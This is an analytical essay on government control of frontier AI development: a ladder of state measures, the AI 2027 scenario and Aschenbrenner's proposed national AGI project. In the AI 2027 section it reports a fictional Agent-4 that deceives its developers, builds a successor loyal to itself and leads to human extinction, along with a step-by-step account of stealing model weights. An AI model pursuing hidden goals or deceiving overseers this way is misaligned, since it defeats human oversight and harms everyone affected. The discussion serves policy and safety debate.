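# Centralised state control of frontier AI development: scenarios and evidence

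## What state control of AI development means

Centralised state control of AI development means that a national government, rather than competing companies, decides who builds the country's most advanced AI systems, what those systems are for and who may use them. Neither the United States nor China has gone that far. The leading American systems come from private companies: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. China's leading developers are also mostly private, though they work under closer state supervision. In several influential scenarios, however, one of the two governments takes over its country's leading companies or merges them into a single national project.

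The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum, with many lesser controls available well short of it. People who argue about "nationalising AI" often mean different points on this continuum, so separate terms for them are useful.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition: some versions add a test of danger to public safety, some governments go by the amount of computing power used in training, and some critics think the phrase is hype. A legal duty needs a threshold that officials can check, and it is hard to check which models are the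 "most capable".

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models, and the processing those chips deliver. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single elementary calculation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The largest training runs probably passed that figure in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, but President Trump had revoked the order by then. Compute is probably the easiest input for a state to take control of, because data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide.

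Training an AI model produces its weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. Files are easy to copy, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can then use and modify these open-weight models without restriction. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models take only a few months to catch up with closed ones. Even if a government forbids a developer to publish its next model, it cannot recall weights that have already been published.

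Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Sources define it differently; Hastings-Woodhouse's definition, for example, covers all cognitive areas rather than nearly all. A scenario in which the state steps in "when AGI is close" therefore needs an account of who makes that judgement and on what evidence.

### Ownership, direction and restriction

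"Control" can mean owning a developer's shares, directing what it builds and for whom, or restricting what it releases or exports.

A state can own most of an AI company without controlling what it does. Suppose a country's treasury buys 60 per cent of a company that trains large models, all in non-voting shares. The treasury collects any dividends, but the founders still choose the products, the customers and the release dates.

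The state could also decide what Larkfield makes without owning any of the company or banning anything. The defence ministry could become Larkfield's largest customer, and another ministry could give scarce chips to developers that work on the government's priorities. Larkfield would then drop its shopping assistant and build a model that reads satellite images.

In another case, Larkfield builds whatever it likes with private money and for private customers, but a regulator must approve each model before Larkfield can sell it or send its weights abroad. The state then controls Larkfield only through restriction, roughly as it does a drug company.

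The distinction holds in real cases, though less clearly. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian attack on state shareholding, discusses two recent Trump administration deals. The administration converted federal grants into a stake of roughly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, and it obtained a "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, which gives Washington unusual power over the company's operations. The two holdings are quite different instruments, though Reason may be right to treat them politically as signs of the same appetite for state power. The golden share is meant to give the government influence, whereas the Intel stake has so far been valuable mainly as an investment. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, says the stake rose in value from $10 billion to $50 billion in under a year, and considers it an open question how a government shareholder would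 exert influence.

The same confusion occurs outside the United States. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI to keep public institutions free of Big Tech's influence. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the slogan conflates having the state fund, build and supervise models with keeping the country's data under national governance. Private Italian or European firms could in principle provide that data governance.

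The Cairo Review goes further and argues that authority over the release of AI models now matters more than ownership of the companies that develop them. That seems right for safety and military use. The argument is much less convincing about who gets the profits, because that dispute is over shares in the companies.

### A ladder of measures

Governments can reach for many instruments, and it is possible to rank them, roughly, by how much freedom they leave the developer.

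1. Funding and procurement. The state offers grants, cheap compute or contracts. A developer can refuse, at the price of the money.
2. Reporting duties. The developer must disclose what it is doing and what has gone wrong, but needs nobody's permission to carry on. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summarises a state law of this type: large developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, the state's emergency office must set up a channel for reporting critical incidents, and violators face civil penalties.
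3. Review before release. Officials examine a model before the public gets it. The review may be voluntary, or it may amount to a licence that the government can withhold.
4. Minority shareholding. The state holds some of the shares, perhaps with votes, board seats or a veto.
5. Compulsory orders. The state makes a company accept government work, or put it ahead of other customers. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president put government orders first and steer industrial supply for national defence.
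6. Merger into a single national project. One government-led effort absorbs or replaces the competing developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three forms that a national project might take: nationalised companies, a new project of the government's own, or a public-private partnership.
7. Full ownership. The state takes the company itself, with or without paying for it.

The order is only approximate. A small passive shareholding (rung 4) constrains a company far less than a compulsory licence does (rung 3). The top two rungs also measure different things, since a merger reduces the number of developers and full ownership changes who owns them. A government could buy one company outright and leave its competitors alone. It could also, in principle, build a single project without buying any company. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that, under a literal reading of the Defense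 Production Act, the president could compel companies to accept contracts and could control the distribution of essential supplies, including compute. If the government's project took all the compute that frontier training needs, nobody else could train a frontier model, whoever owned the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

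Procurement is the hardest measure to rank by how much control it gives the state. The Cairo Review's ladder for the United States starts with visibility (reporting, testing, disclosure of large computing clusters), followed by conditional permission, where the government has a say over risky deployments and the release of weights. In the third stage, operational integration, developers run classified projects, depend on defence contracts and give the state priority on their capacity. Takeover becomes a serious option only if all these stages fail or a crisis intervenes. Contracts are therefore near the top of this ladder, although they are at the bottom of the list above. Both rankings can be right, because the same contract gives the state little influence over a company with thousands of other customers but a lot over one that would go under without it. Commentators use the term "soft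 nationalisation" for cases where a government gains control step by step through contracts, orders, reviews or shareholdings without taking the company over.

### The four parts of a scenario

A scenario in which a government "takes control of AI" is worth testing only if it specifies a trigger, the legal or political means of taking control, an institution that can run the work, and the effect on rivals. A scenario that omits one of these may still come true, but the reader cannot tell how the government gets from one step to the next.

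The trigger is whatever turns official interest into action. The Cairo Review proposes four possible triggers for Washington: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold (in hacking or biology, say), a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Its list for Beijing overlaps but also includes an indispensable company that resists state guidance. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) has a different trigger, financial collapse. (Bruce Schneier, a security writer, wrote it with Nathan Sanders, not Senator Bernie Sanders, who also comes into this debate.) The trigger matters because a state that rescues a bankrupt company can dictate terms to owners who have few alternatives, whereas a state that seizes a thriving one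 in an emergency can expect lawsuits and resignations. Evidence on the likelihood of collapse was mixed in June. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for the year, while Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter.

The lever is the power that makes a company comply. It can be an old statute, a new one, or informal pressure from an important customer. The Defense Production Act attracts people with very different aims. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it as a route to a national-security project, while Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the American left to use it to confiscate the companies without compensation. Its appeal to both camps does not mean the Act would work. The Cairo Review points out that a direct takeover would raise questions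 of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. The compensation question would presumably be hardest to settle under Ackerman's proposal.

Scenarios tend to give the least detail about the institution that would control AI development. It would have to decide which model to train next, run the data centres, keep the researchers and stop the work if it became dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out what a single project would need, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. The requirements include a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of a new model, procedures that let either technical staff or leaders call a halt, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Research would go to something like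 the existing national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the computing operation would become a regulated utility, like water or electricity.

Schneier and Sanders would also cut pay to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied staff leave. This looks like the weakest part of their plan, at least if the aim is to stay at the frontier. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised developer in China, where the state has far more power to compel people, could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state compute. Schneier and Sanders might reply that they want useful public models and have no interest in winning a race to AGI. That reply is coherent, but it means they are proposing a different kind of AI industry.

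State control also involves dealing with rivals at home and abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a successful national project probably has to prevent unauthorised development elsewhere, by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. Foreign governments will respond to this, and perhaps to much milder steps. The Cairo Review mainly warns that Washington and Beijing may each read the other's partial controls as proof of militarisation and tighten their own in reply. It also predicts that American restrictions on release will push foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. Schneier and Sanders mention Chinese competition as a reason why the American companies may fail, but they do not discuss how Beijing would respond to a public takeover, so their scenario meets three of the four parts of this test.

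### Why the question went public in 2026

Until recently, state control of AI was a subject for AI safety researchers, scenario writers and classified policy discussions. The Cairo Review attributes the wider attention to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of its models. Industry leaders were soon discussing nationalisation explicitly. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, though he did not think this very likely on the current path. In June, Bernie Sanders and President Trump both spoke in favour of public shareholdings in AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for the November midterms said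 AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates.

*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from CEI, a free-market think tank, concluded from the June proposals that the argument over owning AI was replacing the argument over regulating it. This was premature. The proposals in circulation after the midterms, which the Democrats won, include mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, neither of which requires state ownership.

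Views on state control do not follow party lines. Bernie Sanders wants the public to share in the wealth and vote on how the companies behave, while Trump talks of a "partnership" with them. Schneier and Sanders think the profit motive has pulled OpenAI and Anthropic away from their founding safety missions. On the other side, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control in the name of safety, security, jobs or wealth-sharing. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, attacked Bernie Sanders's proposal hours before Trump in effect endorsed the idea behind it. Lichtenberg quotes Sacks's warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system. Ackerman, who is far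 to Sacks's left, is also alarmed at how deeply the AI companies have embedded themselves in the security state, but sees this as a reason to expropriate them.

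## The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and two colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a story presenting their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, China nationalises its AI research, and the US government then gradually becomes more involved in the leading American AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee who wrote a scenario in 2021 that foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material in a livelier style.

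The companies are fictional. OpenBrain leads in the United States, with its American rivals three to nine months behind, and DeepCent leads in China. OpenBrain's models are named Agent-0 to Agent-5. Each is better than the last at AI research, so each speeds up work on its successor.

Unlike Schneier and Sanders's proposal, AI 2027 has all four parts of a testable scenario: a trigger, a legal lever, an institution and a response from rivals. Some of these parts are much better supported than others.

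### How the authors built the story

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy and AI technology.

AI 2027 is fairly open about where its forecast becomes less certain. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extrapolates trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI systems in the scenario do much of the AI research, and AI 2027 calls the results much less predictable. It considers it plausible that progress from a competent research engineer to a system better than people at everything could be about five times faster or slower than in the scenario. By October 2027, it acknowledges, the scenario relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans.

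All of this is about technology. Forecasters can extend a trend line for compute, but they have no such trend for decisions by the Chinese leadership. For the political steps, the reader has to rely on the exercises, the expert comments and a few footnotes in which the authors admit that they picked a detail to be concrete. Their later notes on the page are also about timing and don't revise the politics. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half, and in November 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later.

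### China pools its chips

In *AI 2027*, China is short of compute. In mid-2026 it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute, and much of that is old or awkward to use. The scenario's notes put China's stock at 3 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the unit of account), double the figure a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, 800,000 come from Huawei's chips, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. DeepCent does impressive work with what it has but trails OpenBrain by about six months.

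These figures belong to the trend part of the scenario. Romeo Dean, another of its five authors, worked them out in a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). He calls his estimates of who holds how much compute "uncertain but informed" and describes them as relatively independent of the story.

In AI 2027, China's General Secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, which he distrusts. Hawks in the Communist Party then persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits the state to a big push. AI 2027 gives numbers for the chips but none for this decision, which rests on judgement at best. The plot depends on this decision because without it China would have no project able to make full use of a stolen American model.

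The pooling happens in stages. At first the companies share only ideas while they finish their existing work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide up tasks, so one campus might train a new model while another generates its training data. The best researchers gradually merge into a collective under DeepCent. The state also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a huge data centre and secure housing and offices where the researchers will eventually move. More than 80 per cent of new chips go there. The site has enough power for what would be the largest single cluster in the world, but it won't have enough chips to fill that cluster for at least a year.

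Even the Chinese state cannot take control of all the country's compute. When pooling starts, the collective uses almost half of it. The rest runs systems such as social-media recommendation algorithms or is spread across many small clusters, and some companies have already secured chips that they do not want to give up. AI 2027 calls the process nationalisation, but mostly describes direction and merger. The state tells companies where to send their researchers and chips, but the scenario does not describe it buying or seizing the companies.

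The summary of *AI 2027* overstates the zone's share of world compute. It gives the zone 10 per cent, about as much as a single top American laboratory, but that figure fits China as a whole much better. In the full text, the zone holds 40 per cent of China's compute in February 2027, or about 5 per cent of the world's. By August it holds 60 per cent of China's compute, or about 6 per cent of the world's, since China then has 10 per cent of the world total. A chart in the full text shows the zone reaching 70 per cent of Chinese compute by December 2027, which would be about 9 per cent of the world's on Dean's figure of 13 per cent for China's share.

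### The theft of Agent-2

DeepCent's weaker models also help less with research, a problem that more chips do not solve. Chinese intelligence already routinely obtains OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. The weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a well-guarded server, and the spies expect to get only one chance. China's leadership therefore has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain tightens its security first. It waits, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

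In AI 2027, the thieves use an insider's credentials to gain administrator access to about 25 servers. They copy around 4 per cent of the model, roughly 100 gigabytes, from each server, slowly enough to avoid a conspicuous jump in network traffic. At just under a gigabyte a second, each piece leaves the building in a couple of minutes. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

AI 2027 forecasts that no American AI project will be secure against theft by a foreign state by 2027, a claim defended at length elsewhere. The choice of Agent-2 and February 2027 for the theft is a storytelling detail. On RAND's five-level security scale, OpenBrain is at level 2 in early 2026 and level 3 by the middle of that year, while keeping out a determined state requires level 4 or 5. This agrees with the RAND finding that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, but both works rely on RAND, so their agreement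 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, so the stolen copy is very valuable to DeepCent. The Chinese project runs on a mixture of chips that do not connect easily, a problem that pooling makes worse, and its training software is slow and prone to failure as a result. With Agent-2's help, DeepCent largely fixes these software problems within about a month.

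The zone also helps to defend DeepCent. When the American president orders cyberattacks on the company in retaliation, they do little immediate damage because the zone has already cut its outside connections and divided its work into sealed compartments. In one of the endings, however, American attacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow the Chinese project by about 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent. AI 2027 notes that centralisation created a single point of failure.

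### Washington moves into OpenBrain

The US government is already a customer of OpenBrain by the time of the theft. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts to buy cyber, data-analysis and research work directly from the company, under a flexible type of contract with a high priority rating. AI 2027 explicitly presents this arrangement as a device to make the scenario specific, which it does for few other steps. The authors are "not at all confident" that it is the likeliest arrangement.

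In AI 2027, about 50 officials and 200 OpenBrain employees know what Agent-2 can do by January 2027. When the company demonstrates the model to the government in February, a cabinet member raises the possibility of nationalisation. A staffer drafts a memo of options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. The president's advisers from the technology industry tell him that a takeover would destroy what makes the company valuable, and he settles for stricter security terms in the government's contract with OpenBrain.

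After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. In May the contract begins requiring security clearances for everybody who works on the models. Some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their positions, as do employees sympathetic to AI safety, who the authorities fear might become whistleblowers. By August the government is wiretapping employees. It has also drawn up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens the American lead.

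The theft brings in guards, clearances and surveillance, but the government does not get a share in running OpenBrain until October. That month, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in which OpenBrain's researchers report signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. The White House also fears that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and the public is angry about jobs. The government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which officials and company leaders manage the company jointly. The government considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

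In AI 2027, the move from a defence contract to joint management depends on both a foreign theft and a domestic safety scandal. These are separate triggers with different politics, which matters for anyone using the scenario as a forecast. AI 2027 gives no probability for either.

Congress issues subpoenas but hardly affects the outcome. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. Much of the scenario depends on this judgement about American institutions.

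### Two endings

The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is two months behind. "AI 2027" then splits the story into two versions, and the committee votes 6–4 in each.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The US president refuses because America is winning. In 2030, an AI system descended from both countries' models kills almost everyone.

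In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, confirms that Agent-4 has been deceiving it and returns to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. This narrows its lead over DeepCent. To protect the remaining lead, the president negotiates with the other American companies, and their leaders accept what AI 2027 calls "a form of soft nationalization". He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

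The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Members can also read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use its superhuman advice against the rest. AI 2027 treats this danger as real, since some of the people involved are already daydreaming about taking over the world. OpenBrain remains a company, worth $10 trillion by February 2028, so the United States ends up with a single national project that the state does not own.

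In the summary, the committee gains control over humanity's future and "thankfully" generally uses it well, though none of the committee's rules guarantees that.

In *AI 2027*, the American AI companies merge only in the slowdown ending. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and it includes a joint management committee but no merger. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted a hopeful one, and they found it harder because they were steering a bad situation towards a good result. They add that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. Anyone who cites *AI 2027* as a prediction that Washington will merge its AI companies is therefore citing the ending that the authors thought less likely.

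The merger also depends on the chief executives' cooperation. AI 2027 says in a note that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if they resisted. In the scenario, they do not sue, they accept token payments for their compute, and they get positions in the new structure, so the statute does little more than formalise a bargain. Events would unfold differently if even one determined company with good lawyers fought the merger.

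### The pooling arithmetic

A government can pool compute by moving chips from other work, such as ranking videos, to AI research, and by giving one laboratory the chips that several use separately. Neither change creates more chips. If a country has a share *T* of the world's compute, and its government can commit a fraction *p* of that to one project, the project's share is *p* × *T*. Since *p* cannot be more than 1, the project's share cannot exceed *T*.

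Dean does not say how much compute DeepCent has before pooling. He estimates that in late 2024 China had 14 per cent of world compute and used a fifth of it for AGI development, which gives all Chinese developers together about 3 per cent of world compute. This baseline is uncertain, because he later starts from 2 per cent, and from two fifths instead of one fifth. If four equal laboratories had shared the 3 per cent, each would have had 0.75 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for OpenAI, which he uses as the leading American company.

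Dean projects that China will have 13 per cent of world compute at the end of 2027 and will devote nine tenths of it to AGI development in a single national project. That project would have about 12 per cent of world compute, compared with 20 per cent for the leading American company.

On these figures, the largest Chinese project goes from about a seventh of the American leader's compute to three fifths of it. But China's AGI effort as a whole does not gain on the American leader, since 3 to 5 is the same ratio as 12 to 20. In Dean's model, the American company quadruples its share over the same three years through revenue and investment, without government pooling.

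The figures in the story itself are slightly less kind to China:

| Moment in the scenario | China's share of world compute | Largest Chinese project | Leading American project | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024, before pooling | 14% | below 3% | 5% | more than 1.7 to 1 |
| Mid-2026, pooling begins | 12% | just under 6% | about 14% | about 2.3 to 1 |
| August 2027, pooling far advanced | 10% | 7.5–10% | 20% | 2 to 1, or up to 2.7 to 1 |
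| November 2027, after the American merger | about 10% | 7.5–10% | 50% | 5 to 1, or up to 6.7 to 1 |

The 2027 figure for DeepCent is a range because the text and the notes differ. According to the text, almost all Chinese compute is used for DeepCent's work by August. According to the notes, 60 per cent of it is in the zone and another 15 per cent is used elsewhere for less sensitive DeepCent work, a total of 75 per cent.

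Pooling compute narrows the gap for China only as long as the United States does not pool its own. China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, so even pooling all of it leaves DeepCent with half as much as OpenBrain. *AI 2027* has DeepCent progressing at about half of OpenBrain's speed, mainly for this reason. US companies together hold 70 per cent of the world's compute and OpenBrain uses only 20 per cent, so a merger can add a great deal. In the scenario it adds 30 percentage points, and *AI 2027* explains that the other 20 are in small clusters, are doing critical work or would be too hard to secure.

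Later data suggest that the ceiling is even lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The scenario puts China at 12 per cent in mid-2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because Dean counts the compute that China uses rather than owns, including about half of what he assigns to the "rest of the world", much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 5 per cent in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent in gigawatts of electricity, since Chinese chips need more power for the same work. The lower figure is the relevant one here because *AI 2027* uses H100-equivalents. If 5 per cent is right, a project that pooled all of China's compute would have a quarter as much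 as an American company with 20 per cent, and a tenth as much as a merged American project.

Dean's estimates for American compute have been more accurate. He expected OpenAI to have about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and to average 1 million over 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates 386,000 for 2024 and 1.7 million for 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, though it considers the evidence too limited to establish a stable trend. American compute is concentrating in a few companies, much as the scenario describes, and this has not required government action.

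### Objections to the politics

Some critics doubt that Beijing is in this race. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a study of how Chinese media and bloggers received the scenario, cites two sceptical assessments. The journalist Garrison Lovely found no substantive proof that China was racing towards AGI. An April 2025 debate at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, ended in the sceptics' favour, on the grounds that private companies were driving development and officials cared mostly about practical applications.

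This does not refute the scenario, because AI 2027 has China's General Secretary commit to the AI race only in mid-2026, and ChinaTalk itself warned that its view was a snapshot. But there was little visible evidence for that commitment when the scenario was written, and everything on the Chinese side follows from it.

Many Chinese commenters on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, also objected that the scenario casts China as the villain. Some suspected that its purpose was to influence American policy, and one, Hu Yiming, criticised its treatment of semiconductor controls in particular. AI 2027 had already addressed the charge of advocacy, stating that its authors are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope that none of it comes true. It also does not portray China only as a villain, since in both endings Beijing wants a mutual slowdown and Washington prefers to press its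 advantage.

The commenters do have a point about the role China plays in the plot. Whenever somebody at OpenBrain proposes to slow down, somebody else answers that DeepCent is only two or three months behind. DeepCent is that close because of the theft and the pooling, which is the least supported political step in the scenario. If DeepCent had been a year behind, the case for continuing with Agent-4 would have been much weaker, and the committee might well have voted differently. The pooling is therefore partly responsible for the scenario's most frightening outcome.

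Another Zhihu commenter, Zhang Shengwu, argued that geopolitical instability and human factors could distort the timeline in ways the scenario does not fully capture. AI 2027 itself calls its task impossible, comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war, but defends the attempt on the ground that a concrete story exposes questions that an abstract one hides. It also offered prizes for rival scenarios. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it gives no reason to believe any particular step in the scenario.

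### What Chinese-language media left out

The study of Chinese coverage examined nine items, mostly from the first few days after publication: news articles, a forum thread, videos and blog posts. Its main finding is that many of them left China out of the story. The most prominent of these, an article on the mainstream platforms Sina Finance and The Paper, printed a timeline of the scenario with every Chinese element removed, including the prediction that Beijing will nationalise AI research.

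"Many" needs some care with a sample of nine items. By the study's own descriptions, about four of them omit the rivalry completely or almost completely. One of these is a video of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, which lacks the sections on the race with China and on nationalisation. The study attributes this to editorial preference, but the video contains the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation, and the uploader may have stopped there for more mundane reasons.

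Other writers kept the political content but took precautions. Liu Wei's blog covered the pooling of research and the theft of the weights but called China by a nickname, "East Big". A post on the developer site Juejin retold nearly everything, including the parts about Taiwan, under a title that presented it as science fiction, and had 24 views two weeks later. The Zhihu thread, where people argued openly about all of these subjects, had more than 155,000 views, which seems inconsistent with the study's remark that engagement was uniformly low.

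The study proposes using such omissions to gauge the Chinese leadership's views. If Beijing came to regard AGI as a national security priority, its censors would probably block foreign forecasts more consistently and impose a more uniform line at home. The idea is sensible, but omissions are hard to interpret because outsiders cannot tell whether they result from a blogger's caution, an editor's guideline or an official order. According to the study, self-censorship is the most likely explanation for the sanitised posts. The *AI 2027* website itself, which depicts a coup against the Communist Party, remained accessible in China without special software. Officials may have been indifferent to the AGI race, or censors may have decided that too few people were reading the site to justify blocking it.

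## American proposals for a government AGI project

The idea of the US government taking a role in the leading AI companies is older than AI 2027. In June 2024, ten months before that scenario appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running the country's AGI effort in some form by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

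*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national project, treats Aschenbrenner's and the Commission's texts as parts of one growing movement. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He predicts that the government will step in whether anyone likes it or not, and he will have been wrong if no project appears by 2028. The Commission wanted Congress to start a project because it evidently did not expect one to start otherwise, so the lack of a project by then would mean only that Congress had not followed its recommendation.

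### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with a forecast that AI systems would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and would bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Models trained on clusters costing over $100 billion would do the jobs of software engineers and other remote workers by 2027 or 2028. AI systems would then automate AI research and produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, by 2030.

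Aschenbrenner also argues that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition suffered 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even allow a country to find and disable its enemy's nuclear forces.

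He thought China could compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing from it. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips were only two or three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. Electricity would be the main constraint on the largest clusters, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, which might be worth as much as a cluster ten times larger, but they would lose that advantage if the algorithms were stolen.

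In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner criticises AI companies for comparing their security with that of other start-ups rather than defence projects. He doubts that any private company could withstand a full-scale effort by Chinese intelligence. He argues that keeping Chinese intelligence out would require strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and physical protection for data centres, and that only a government can provide much of this.

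Aschenbrenner also argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive should not control it alone. He says courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. He thinks competing companies would also find it hard to stop for safety. He imagines ambiguous test results that call for a three-month delay to the next training run, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He thinks regulation is too slow for decisions like that, and he is "not confident" that a government project would make them well either.

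The last premise is that the US government will come to take AI seriously. Aschenbrenner recalls early March 2020, when hardly anyone in authority took Covid seriously. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The government took longer to commit to the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the resulting committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and the full effort started in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the response to AI to be late and clumsy too, and then enormous. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, or the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the companies.

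### The form and date of The Project

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government AGI project, which he called "The Project", to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed.

Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, probably set up through defence contracts and similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. His proposal does not require literal nationalisation, though he does not rule it out. The leading companies would merge, "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, because even the vice president was not told about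 the Manhattan Project. On the ladder of measures, this is a single national project without state ownership, and a form of soft nationalisation.

The project Aschenbrenner describes would be unusually private in one respect. He points out that American companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them hold a finished one. He also expects the AI companies to turn to civilian products once the worst danger has passed, just as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

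### Which premises carry the conclusion

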